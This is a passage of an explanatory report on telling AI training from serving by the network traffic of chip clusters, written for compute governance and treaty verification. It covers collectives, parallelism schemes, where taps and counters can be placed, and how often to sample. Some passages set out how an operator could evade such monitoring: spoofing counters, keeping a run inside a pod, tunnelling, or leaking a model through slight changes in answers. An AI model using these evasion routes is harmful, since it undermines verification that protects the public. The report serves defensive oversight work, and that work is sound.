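# Telling data-parallel training from model serving by collective communication traffic

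## Why training and serving both use collectives, and why anyone needs to tell them apart

Large AI models run on clusters of computers joined by a fast network. Each computer has several specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). A cluster can train a language model or serve it. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well. Serving, also called inference, uses the finished model to answer requests without changing the weights. In both jobs the chips constantly exchange data, much of it through collectives, which are operations that every chip in a group takes part in. The practical question is whether an outsider who can see the traffic between the chips, but not the code running on them, can tell which job the cluster is doing.

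Telling training from serving matters because most rules on computing power apply to training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the serving stage, says this is because training was, for a time, where computing power turned into capability. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies with clusters above 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both regimes relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that neither included an independent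 technical check.

Cloud companies could do the checking. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that customers declare what a large workload is for and that the provider compare the declaration with what the hardware is doing. Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance, including power draw and the use of bandwidth between machines. By design, they do not normally inspect the customer's code or training data. Heim and colleagues rated detecting large training and serving workloads "likely feasible", a judgement based partly on interviews with six providers and partly on classifiers built for related tasks. One of those classifiers sorted AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator.

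The amount of computing a customer uses helps identify who could be training a large model, but it doesn't establish that they are. They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. (At the chip's rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, these figures give nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so somewhat fewer chips would do.) Few customers have anywhere near that many chips, but one that does could use the same chip-hours for a single large run, many small ones, or serving a popular model, and the bill would look much the same.

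States checking an agreement may also need to tell training from serving, and their job is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how governments such as those of the United States and China could show each other that known chips are not being used for a large training run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a 2025 treaty proposal that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but allow inference, and notes that this would require telling the two apart on monitored hardware. Many cloud customers have little reason to disguise what they do, but a government that breaks an agreement has both a reason and the money to do so. It also controls the whole data centre, so it can split one large job into pieces that look innocent. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025),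 in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems.

### The collectives, with four chips

Programs for AI clusters mostly leave communication to a library, which on Nvidia hardware is usually NCCL, the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library. The program specifies an operation over a group of chips, and the library determines which chips send what data to which others. Four operations matter most here. Suppose chips A, B, C and D each hold an array of four numbers. The numbers use powers of ten so that each chip's contribution stays visible in the sums.

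| Chip | At the start | After an all-reduce | After a reduce-scatter | After an all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2222 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| C | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3333 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| D | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

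An all-reduce adds the arrays position by position and gives every chip the full result. A reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each chip with only one slice of the result. In an all-gather, each chip contributes a slice and every chip ends up with all of them, with no arithmetic. Running an all-gather on the reduce-scatter column therefore produces the all-reduce column, an equivalence that NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* states. In an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to each of the others, also with no arithmetic. Here every chip sends its first number to A, its second to B and so on.

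The amount of data each chip sends in an all-reduce depends on how the library schedules it. If every chip sent its whole array of S bytes to each of the others, each chip in a group of N would send (N − 1) × S bytes. The usual method for large arrays is a ring, in which A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. For the first position of the array, B sends its 10 to C, which adds 100 and sends 110 to D. D adds 1000 and sends 1110 to A, which adds its own 1 to get 1111. The other three positions travel round the ring at the same time from other starting points, so each chip sends one number in each of three rounds. These rounds make up the reduce-scatter. Three more rounds, the all-gather, carry the finished slices round the ring.

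For N chips and an array of S bytes, each slice is S/N bytes and each half takes N − 1 rounds. So each chip sends:

- (N − 1)/N × S bytes for a reduce-scatter
- (N − 1)/N × S bytes for an all-gather, where S is the size of the complete gathered array
- 2(N − 1)/N × S bytes for an all-reduce

In the example, that is 2 × 3/4 × 4 = 6 numbers per chip, which matches the six rounds. As the group grows, all-reduce traffic per chip approaches a limit of 2S. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, derives the all-reduce expression this way, and AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* gives the same three expressions as approximations.

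The main alternative is a tree, in which sums flow up the branches to a root and the total flows back down. Avesani and colleagues show that a tree moves the same number of bytes overall, 2(N − 1) × S across the group, but in about 2 log₂ N rounds instead of 2(N − 1). With 1,024 chips, that means 20 rounds instead of 2,046, so trees suit small messages, where the delay of each round dominates. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying NCCL* that NCCL makes this choice itself each time a program calls for a collective. The volume of an all-reduce is therefore a more consistent guide to identifying it than the pattern of partners. In the version of NCCL they examined, an all-to-all was a set of ordinary sends and receives issued together. A flow record, which logs the source, destination, start time, size and duration of a transfer, has no field for the name of the collective.

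### What the chips are working on

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight changed. A full set of gradients is therefore about as large as the model. An optimizer ends the step by using the gradients to update the weights. Avesani and colleagues give one to ten million tokens as a typical batch for one step. That much text rarely fits in memory at once, so chips often process several smaller batches and add up the gradients before a single update.

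Serving needs only the forward pass, which it runs in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and stores each token's "keys" and "values", intermediate results used to compute later tokens, in the key-value cache. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model, which reads the cache and adds to it. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode.

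Training and serving a large model both require more than one chip. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, more than many accelerators can hold, and training needs another four to ten times that much memory for gradients, optimizer data and intermediate results. Chips that share a model have to exchange partial results during both training and serving, so collectives on a network are not by themselves evidence of training.

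Training also takes a long time. In a deliberately rough calculation, Avesani and colleagues estimate that training a model with 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take more than three years on one GPU. Developers therefore run many copies of a model in parallel.

### Four ways of dividing the work

In data parallelism, each replica, a complete copy of the model on one or more chips, processes different text and computes its own gradients. An all-reduce then combines the gradients so that every replica makes the same update. This exchange is as large as the gradients but happens only once per training step. In sharded data parallelism (FSDP and ZeRO are the common versions), the chips divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among themselves. They gather the weights before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, then reduce-scatter the gradients. Each of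 these three operations moves about half as much data as an all-reduce, so the total traffic is about 1.5 times that of the plain method. In both methods, the gradient exchange happens only in training because serving does not compute gradients.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer over several chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's result, so the chips must combine their parts before continuing. They exchange activations, the intermediate values for the tokens being processed, so the size of a transfer depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model rather than its number of weights. The standard scheme uses two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. A model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, therefore needs 384 all-reduces for each batch in training and 192 for each forward pass in serving, and serving repeats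 the forward pass for every token it decodes. Training and serving both use tensor parallelism, and AMD's *ATOM Distributed Inference Guide* lists the same all-reduce for it in serving. Because these frequent exchanges need low latency, operators usually keep them on the scale-up network, the very fast links inside a server or rack, rather than the slower scale-out network that joins servers and racks.

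Pipeline parallelism, which both training and serving can use, assigns successive groups of layers to successive chips. Each stage sends its activations point to point to the next, so this is not strictly a collective. Training also sends the gradients of those activations back during the backward pass, which serving does not do. Transfers happen once per batch at each boundary between stages. If the operator splits the batch into micro-batches, the transfers are smaller and more frequent, but the total data sent is the same.

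Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so in the forward pass each of these layers needs one all-to-all to send tokens to their experts and another to return the results. Training adds a matching pair in the backward pass. If the router picks K experts per token and spreads the load evenly, each of N chips sends about K(N − 1)/N times its own token data in each all-to-all. Serving software also uses expert parallelism. For example, one configuration in *Expert Parallel Deployment*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, puts a full copy of the attention weights on each of eight GPUs and divides the experts among them.

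Large training runs combine these methods, typically using tensor parallelism inside a server and data parallelism between servers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that traffic within a server helps distinguish training from serving, since both benefit from splitting a model within a server.

### Replicas in training and in serving

A busy service also runs many replicas, and its operators often call this data parallelism too, but the traffic differs from that of training. According to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, the replicas "process independent batches of requests". AWS describes the same arrangement on its Trainium chips: each replica takes its own requests from a load balancer, schedules its own prefill and decode, and returns its own results, so one can be reading a prompt while another is halfway through an answer. Both are suppliers' descriptions of how their software works, not network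 measurements. The replicas can work independently because the weights are fixed and one user's answer does not depend on another's.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this. When units that vLLM and AWS call data-parallel share one set of experts, they must stay synchronized through every forward pass, even if there are too few requests to occupy them all. Strictly, these units are parts of one large replica, because none of them holds the complete model. Separate serving units also sometimes communicate with each other. AMD's serving guide lists an all-reduce alongside data parallelism. This all-reduce runs on the host processors instead of the AI chips and is presumably for coordination.

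Training replicas, by contrast, depend on each other. If each applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many models, each trained on a fraction of the data. The replicas have to combine their updates, and in ordinary data parallelism they do so at every step, exchanging about as much data as the model itself contains. Scher and Thiergart argue for limiting bandwidth between groups of chips because training has to link its separate batches to share gradients, while serving can leave them unconnected and needs to send little more than the tokens of requests and answers between groups.

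## Choosing where to measure and how often

Gradients passing between replicas are the traffic an inspector most wants to find, and they show up only at points between the replicas. Scher and Thiergart expect that limiting traffic at such a boundary would require physical access to the hardware but no access to the code. Finding the boundary is harder because an AI cluster's network has several tiers, including scale-up links, layers of scale-out switches, and links to storage and the outside world. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it, captures traffic that crosses its own tier or goes to a higher one. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that a tap misses all traffic that stays on lower tiers. Measuring close to the chips captures more of the job's traffic, but it is harder and requires help from more companies.

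### Inside the server and the rack

The links between chips in one server or rack carry nearly all the tensor-parallel traffic, and as much of the other traffic as fits, but they are very hard to tap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a tap would have to keep up with terabytes per second on links whose design is proprietary, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The connection between a chip and its memory is no easier to tap, since manufacturers package the two together.

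Most of these short links are copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. On fibre, a passive splitter can send a few per cent of the light to a monitor while the rest continues to its destination. A copper signal at current speeds has no power to spare. According to Cankaya, it can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, so that only about one part in 30,000 of its power arrives, and the receiver needs a signal processor to recover the bits. A copper tap would have to do the same processing and then send the signal on. The switch maker could build a monitoring port into the switch chip, which adds no delay but requires custom silicon. Alternatively, the link could include a retimer, a chip that cleans up and re-sends the signal. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and their makers would have to add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a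 year before manufacturing starts.

The amount of traffic hidden this way has grown with the number of chips in a rack. In Nvidia's older servers, NVLink joined eight GPUs, and anything larger had to use the switched network. Nebius' *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes the newer arrangement, in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs and InfiniBand only connects one rack to another. If 72 GPUs sit in nine servers of eight, about 90% of the possible pairs can communicate only through the switched network. In a single 72-GPU rack, no pair needs that network. A small training run with nine replicas of eight GPUs each would once have sent its gradients between servers, where a switch could record them, but in one of these racks it can exchange them all over NVLink.

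Large runs lose less of their visibility. A 72-GPU rack has about 13.5 terabytes of memory. Training a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-R1, takes roughly 7 to 15 terabytes, counting gradients, optimizer data and intermediate results. A whole training replica of that size therefore fits in one rack or two, and most of its tensor, pipeline and expert traffic can disappear from the outer network. Its gradient exchange with replicas in other racks cannot. For a run spread over hundreds of racks, then, the traffic that remains visible is largely the traffic that distinguishes training from serving. (This is a calculation from memory sizes. Nobody has measured it.)

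A run that fits inside one of these groups leaves no such trace. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without its traffic crossing a tap on the links between pods. He makes a similar claim about NVL576, a planned Nvidia rack with 576 GPUs, but that looks too strong for the largest runs. At the rated speed and utilisation used earlier, 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s. To match that, each GPU in the rack would have to be some 65 times as fast as an H100, while each chip in a 9,000-chip pod would have to be only about four times as fast. Taps between pods could therefore miss a frontier run, while taps between racks would mainly miss smaller or much slower runs.

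### Network cards and switches

Every server's network cards already count the bytes and packets they send and receive, and a small program on each server can read those counters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a trial on two servers and estimates that the work takes a couple of person-weeks, with no hardware to buy. The counters include any data-, pipeline- or expert-parallel traffic that leaves the server. They miss tensor-parallel traffic inside it, although a similar counter on the server's internal bus can cover chips that communicate over that bus.

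A counter reports total traffic but not its destinations, so a server sending ten gigabytes per second might be sharing gradients with other replicas, or it might be a prefill server passing key-value caches to the servers that decode. The figures also come from software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". This is a serious problem for a foreign inspector, though hardly one for an operator monitoring its own cluster.

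As one remedy, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests replacing the network card with a modified one that has a processor outsiders can audit. Third parties might be able to build this card without the AI chip maker's help, but building the same functions into the chips would require it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the functions into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for new chips to replace old ones in frontier work.

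Switches can supply the missing destinations. Many data centres use port mirroring, in which a switch copies the relevant parts of each packet to a separate server. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used a common version, ERSPAN, on a production training platform whose operator could not see its customers' code or settings. Besides the usual fields, its flow records listed the switches that each transfer passed through. The records included data-parallel and pipeline-parallel traffic but not tensor-parallel traffic, which stayed inside the servers, so *LLMPrism* needed the operator's map of the cluster to work out which GPUs in a server belonged to the same job.

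One minute of records was enough to group the GPUs into jobs and label the links between GPUs as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel. But the platform was for training, so the result does not test whether the same records would separate training from serving. Heavy traffic at a switch does not prove that a cluster is training a model, because serving uses these switches too. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) describes serving deployments with separate prefill and decode hardware that span hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

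For a cloud provider, switch records are probably the best starting point, because the provider owns the switches, often has mirroring in place, and does not need the customer to install anything. But an inspector who distrusts the operator must consider how the operator configured the switches and whether some cables bypass them.

### Taps on the fibre between racks

An optical tap does not rely on the operator's switches. It needs physical access and the operator's consent but, on suitable fibre, no help from the chip maker. However, it takes light from the main link. Diverting 10% weakens the link's signal by about half a decibel, which Cankaya expects to raise the failure rate measurably across a large fleet. Diverting 5% weakens it less but gives the monitor a fainter signal.

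Whether a link can spare the light also depends on the type of fibre. Links between large units of a cluster usually run on single-mode fibre, which can spare it. Shorter links often use cheaper multimode fibre, which cannot spare it with standard cabling. The operator would then have to replace the transceivers, the modules that convert between light and electrical signals. That would cost about 1% of the data centre's cost, or 0.1% if the buyer specified the right ones from the start. Google's pods are a special case because they send light both ways down a single fibre, and their optical switches already use up much of the spare signal.

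These differences explain most of the range in Cankaya's estimate that taps on the compute network would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre. The low figure is for taps on the links between units of 256 GPUs, each unit costing about $12 million. An installer puts a splitter on each of a unit's 256 outgoing fibres, and an optical switch connects them to a processor one at a time, at random. This equipment costs about $25,000 per unit. Taps closer to the chips capture more pipeline and expert traffic but cost more. All these estimates cover parts and exclude the physical security needed to stop anyone bypassing the taps.

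The low price also depends on capturing only about 0.01% of the traffic. Copying everything is impractical. Baker and colleagues calculate that at 100 gigabytes per second, a typical rate for a server-level tap, a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds. Sparse sampling works for checking contents because the operator cannot predict which piece of data the inspector will pick. But to find a repeating pattern in the timing, a sampler that moves from link to link would have to stay on each one for several training steps, or record only sizes and times, which take up far less space.

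Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by 2027. At one optical switch per 256 chips, covering them all would take about 390,000 switches, and manufacturers made only around 10,000 in 2023. Both sides would also have to trust the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that each party can inspect, with scans of the devices and more destructive checks on a random sample. Prototypes exist, but Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* rates the work on assuring that taps are correctly installed as "not on track".

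### Storage and outside links

The storage network also carries evidence of whether a job is training or serving, although it carries none of the parallelism traffic. Training reads data and periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually the optimizer state. Serving loads weights when it starts and rarely needs to write new ones. However, serving may move key-value caches to and from storage, so a large write alone is not conclusive. An operator trying to hide training could also keep checkpoints in other machines' memory for a while instead of in storage.

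Cankaya thinks taps could log the time and fingerprint of every storage transfer without keeping the data. He estimates in one passage that this would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the data centre, and in another 0.6% to 0.75%. The parts he lists add up to roughly $35,000 to $60,000 per $12 million unit, which supports the lower range if the storage network already has suitable fibre. The operator has to cooperate, and it helps if storage has its own cables, but in some data centres storage traffic shares switches with other traffic.

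Outside links are much cheaper to watch because answers to users are small. In Cankaya's worked example, 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model produce 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it overhead, that is 0.77 gigabits per second. The same GPUs' links to the rest of the compute network could have a capacity of about 205 terabits per second, over 250,000 times as much. Even after allowing for 100 times more outside traffic than this example implies, Cankaya prices the tap hardware for a 200,000-GPU data centre at $885,000, just under 0.01% of the data centre's cost of about $9.3 billion.

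By measuring traffic on the data centre's external links, an inspector can learn whether it is exchanging a plausible volume of requests and answers with users. A busy cluster with almost no outside traffic could be training, but it could also be generating text for internal use. The external links carry no collective traffic unless a job runs across several sites. Some jobs do. Slides from the network equipment maker 1Finity (2026) describe "scale across" links that extend the training network between distant data centres, and gradients on such a link would be visible from outside the building.

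*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use for outside links. A gateway would record a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving the cluster, so that an operator could not easily get the results of a secret job out of the building. This depends on guards or sensors to make sure there is no other way out. An operator could also still send data through the gateway by hiding it in small variations of the cluster's normal answers. In the paper's worst case, a 200,000-GPU cluster could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Watching the outside links alone would therefore not rule out secret training.

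### Metadata, contents and encryption

All these instruments can record at least some metadata (the size, time and endpoints of each transfer), and some can also record contents. Contents allow more detailed checks. For example, an inspector who captures part of a gradient can rerun the declared training step on trusted hardware and see whether the numbers match. The operator will not want to hand over model weights or customers' prompts for this, so Cankaya proposes that the taps send only hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. The operator would keep the data and produce a random sample on demand inside a secure facility.

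*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking treaties between rival states, argues that knowing only the split between training and serving would not be enough to catch covert AI development. The objection is fair for agreements with detailed rules about what a model may do. If an agreement only bans large training runs, the split is most of what the inspector needs to know, and metadata exposes much less.

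Metadata also remains readable under most encryption. Encryption scrambles the contents of a packet, but switches still need a readable header to deliver it, so an observer can usually see who sent how much to whom, and when. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would handle encrypted traffic by processing the readable headers and fingerprinting the scrambled contents. But if the operator wraps many connections in one encrypted tunnel, the headers show only the two ends of the tunnel. Padding and dummy traffic can also disguise sizes and times, but they use extra bandwidth.

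Encryption inside clusters is still uncommon. Cankaya reports that Nvidia is moving towards it, including on NVLink, while Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt the links between chips. If the operator holds the keys, an inspector can ask for them afterwards. Some hardware hides the keys even from the operator, and an inspector may then have to rely on metadata.

### How often to take a reading

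To detect a cycle that lasts T seconds, an instrument has to take readings less than T/2 seconds apart. (Engineers know this as the Nyquist limit.) Suppose a training step takes two seconds, and a server sends 20 gigabytes in the last half-second of each step. The readings then depend on the interval:

- **Every half-second:** 0, 0, 0, 20, then the same again. If a reading happens to fall in the middle of a burst, the pattern becomes 10, 0, 0, 10, and the two-second cycle is still clear.
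- **Every second:** 0, 20, 0, 20 if the readings fall between bursts. If every other reading falls in the middle of one, the result is 10, 10, 10, 10, and the cycle has vanished.
- **Every 15 seconds:** alternately seven and eight bursts, or 140 and 160 gigabytes. As average rates these are 9.3 and 10.7 gigabytes per second, which looks nearly flat. The small wobble that remains repeats every 30 seconds, a period that has nothing to do with the job.

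Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into the last case when 15-second readings showed their training bursts as a flat line. They consider ten seconds a reasonable step time for a large model, which would require readings less than five seconds apart. Infrequent readings still give an accurate total because the counters add up every byte between readings, so a test based on volume can use them even when a test based on rhythm cannot.

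Serving has much faster cycles. Cankaya gives 10 to 100 milliseconds per token as typical, so following a single decode loop would require readings less than half that time apart, or under 5 to 50 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 96-layer model that performs 192 all-reduces per forward pass performs one about every 0.16 milliseconds. Following these would require readings less than 0.08 milliseconds apart, on the scale-up links where taps are hardest to install. The recording equipment is fast enough, since stock exchanges already use taps that time packets to the nanosecond.

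Reading 10,000 network cards 100 times a second, at 16 bytes per reading, produces only 16 megabytes per second, so data volume is not the obstacle to reading counters faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin attribute the difficulty to engineering. Their off-the-shelf monitor could not go that fast, and they thought that keeping readings from different machines aligned to the millisecond might be a separate project.

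Flow records avoid the limits of a fixed sampling interval by giving each transfer its own start time, but only if the logger opens a new record for each burst. A single record for a connection that lasts all day doesn't show when the bursts occurred. The observation also has to cover several cycles. One minute includes 30 two-second steps but only six ten-second steps. The half-cycle rule is a bare minimum, and measuring how long each burst lasts takes finer timing.

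| Observation point | Question it can answer | Timing it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up links | How do the chips in a server or rack divide up a model? | Under 15 milliseconds to follow a 30-millisecond decode cycle |
| Network-card counters | How much data does each server exchange with the others? | Minutes for volume, under half a step for rhythm |
| Switch flow records | Which chips exchange data across servers, and do they do it in regular steps? | A start time for each burst, over several steps |
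| Optical taps between racks | Do separate racks share gradients, and do the contents match the operator's account? | Several steps on each link for rhythm, random samples for contents |
| Storage network | Is the cluster saving new weights or only loading existing ones? | Minutes, or less if checkpoints are frequent |
| Outside links | Is the data centre answering users, and does a job extend to other sites? | Minutes for volume, under half a step for training across sites |

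## Calculating the traffic of a training run

To interpret a reading of 4 gigabytes per second on a network card, an inspector needs to know how much traffic a training run would produce there. For gradients, the inspector can easily calculate this from the size and layout of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 2,048 chips, with 4 million tokens per training step and 16-bit gradients. With eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server and four pipeline stages, each replica takes 32 chips, so the cluster holds 64 replicas.

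### Bytes per step and seconds per step

1. Each chip in a replica holds 70 billion ÷ 32, or about 2.19 billion weights. At two bytes each, their gradients take up about 4.4 gigabytes.
2. Each chip shares a ring with the 63 chips that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. For an all-reduce it sends 2 × 63/64 × 4.375, or about 8.6 gigabytes.
3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. That makes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million = 1.68 × 10^18 operations per step, or 8.2 × 10^14 per chip.
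4. If each chip sustains 400 teraflop/s (400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed), the step takes about 2.05 seconds.

Each chip sends about 4.2 gigabytes per second, averaged over the step. A 400-gigabit link can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so it could send all of the step's traffic in a 0.17-second burst and carry no gradients for the rest of the step.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for data-parallel traffic. Its model of a full training step predicted computing and communication time with about 95% accuracy for real runs of GPT-style models with 1.5 to 145 billion weights. Most of those runs had only two replicas, so they barely test what happens with 64. A small experiment in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on training across a fleet of Macs, gives a little more evidence. With 4 to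 24 machines in the ring, large all-reduces ran at 98% or more of the speed the 10-gigabit links allowed, which fits the formula's prediction that traffic per chip hardly grows with the number of replicas. In the example, going from 64 to 128 replicas would add less than 1% to the traffic per chip.

The step time is less certain than the byte count. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass, which raises the arithmetic to about eight operations per weight per token and the example's step to 2.7 seconds. Real steps also vary widely. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical steps at a few seconds. But *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), which covers ByteDance's production training, lists steps of 40 seconds on 240 GPUs and 8 seconds on 1,440 for a standard training program with about 6 million tokens per step.

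The size of the model cancels out of the average rate. A model twice as large has twice the gradients, but its steps also take twice as long, so each chip still averages 4.2 gigabytes per second. With b bytes per gradient, d replicas, F operations per second per chip and T tokens per step, the two calculations above combine to give:

average rate per chip = b × (d − 1) × F ÷ (3 × T)

The average depends mostly on the number of tokens each replica processes between exchanges, here 62,500. To determine the model's size, an inspector has to measure the bytes in a single step.

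### Tensor, pipeline and expert traffic

Gradients are a small part of what the chips send. Suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, like the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The activations for one replica's 62,500 tokens take up about 1 gigabyte. Each chip works on 20 layers and takes part in four all-reduces per layer, so over the step it sends about 143 gigabytes of tensor-parallel data, nearly 17 times its gradient traffic. All of that stays on the links inside the server. A chip in a middle pipeline stage also sends its neighbours in other servers 0.26 gigabytes if the server's eight chips split each transfer, or 2 gigabytes if each chip sends a full copy.

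Findings on which kind of traffic dominates differ partly because studies count different traffic and use different batch sizes. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the bytes in their runs, and they treated the gradient exchange as negligible. In *MonkeyTree*, Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) concluded that data-parallel traffic dominates the network, but they counted only traffic that leaves the server. For a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on 128 GPUs with four replicas, they give 840 gigabytes of data-parallel traffic and 48 gigabytes of pipeline traffic per step, with 35.8 terabytes of tensor-parallel traffic staying inside the servers. The 840 gigabytes is exactly what the ring formula gives, so they probably calculated it. With only two replicas, Li and colleagues could give each one more than 1.5 million tokens per step, which multiplies the tensor-parallel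 traffic but doesn't change the gradient exchange.

The traffic of mixture-of-experts training is harder to predict because the router decides where each token goes. But in a model with 1.3 billion weights, Li and colleagues found that the second all-to-all in each expert layer reverses the first. They also found that the backward pass repeats the forward pattern, because gradients must pass through the same experts. Serving has no backward pass, so it should not produce this repetition.

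### Sharding, overlap and accumulation

Few runs produce one clean burst per step, partly because of sharding. The milder forms of sharding, ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2, give every chip a slice of the weights to update. A reduce-scatter delivers the gradients for that slice, the chip updates it, and an all-gather sends the new weights to the other chips. Avesani and colleagues point out that this moves about as much data as an all-reduce, with the weight update between the reduce-scatter and the all-gather. In the example, each of these moves 4.3 gigabytes.

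ZeRO-3 and FSDP gather the weights twice and perform one reduce-scatter, which brings the total to 12.9 gigabytes per chip. The software usually makes these transfers layer by layer. The forward pass accounts for a third of the traffic and a third of the arithmetic, so if the transfers kept pace exactly with the computation, each chip would send a steady 6.3 gigabytes per second throughout the step, and a byte counter would show almost no periodic variation. Real transfers will be less even.

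Meta combines the two approaches on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of about 4,000 GPUs, each of which shards one copy of the model. The groups exchange gradients only at the end of each step, through an all-reduce. Each group sends out about twice the size of the full set of gradients, however many chips share the copy. In the 70-billion example that is 276 gigabytes per replica per step. Meta designed this all-reduce to run between zones of a data centre and between buildings, so it would cross the long fibre links where taps are most practical.

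Overlapping communication with computation also makes the burst of traffic less distinct. The backward pass computes the last layers' gradients first, and training software starts sending them before the rest are ready. It collects finished gradients into buckets, often of 25 megabytes, and starts a collective each time one fills up. *MCCL* includes an artificial step with eighteen such buckets on 24 Macs. The all-reduces took 0.74 seconds and the computing 1.09, but communication added only 45 milliseconds to the step, because about 94% of it ran during the backward pass. Engineers call such communication hidden, though the links still carried data for 0.74 seconds. Si and colleagues likewise describe data-parallel collectives at Meta as large but often well hidden. If the example's exchange were spread evenly over its 1.4-second backward pass, each chip would send 6.3 gigabytes per second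 for two-thirds of the step and nothing for the remaining third.

Gradient accumulation works against this smoothing. If a replica splits its 62,500 tokens into eight micro-batches, the gradients aren't final until the last one, whose backward pass takes only about 0.17 seconds. The exchange has to happen around then, or it delays the next step. Pipeline stages also finish at different times. Ye and colleagues modelled a 7-billion-weight GPT with four stages, and the final stage started exchanging gradients while earlier stages were still computing. The exchange's demand on the network rose and fell in steps, whereas pipeline traffic came in rectangular blocks.

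Accumulating over more tokens leaves the exchange the same size and makes it rarer. With 16 million tokens per step, the example's chips would still send 8.6 gigabytes each, but every 8.2 seconds, and the average would fall to about 1 gigabyte per second. (Low-communication training, which a later section covers, stretches the interval much further.)

The volume of traffic depends on the gradients' number format. *GeoFP8* (2026), a method for exchanging 8-bit gradients, notes that the bytes sent fall in proportion to the bits per value, and NCCL has supported an 8-bit format since early 2025. *ZipCCL* (2026) notes that developers often sum gradients in 32 bits so that small numbers don't vanish when added to large ones. Summing in 32 bits doubles the volume relative to 16 bits.

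Some compression methods also change which chips exchange data. In *ZipCCL*, the chips can replace a reduce-scatter with an all-to-all of compressed slices, which each chip then adds up locally at high precision. *MegaScale-MoE* describes a similar substitution using 8-bit numbers. With this substitution, a chip in the example would send gradients to 63 others instead of to one, as in a ring. An inspector who assumed that all-to-all traffic always came from expert parallelism would misidentify this gradient traffic.

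| Version of the example | Sent per chip per step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain all-reduce, no overlap | 8.6 GB | One 0.17-second burst after the backward pass |
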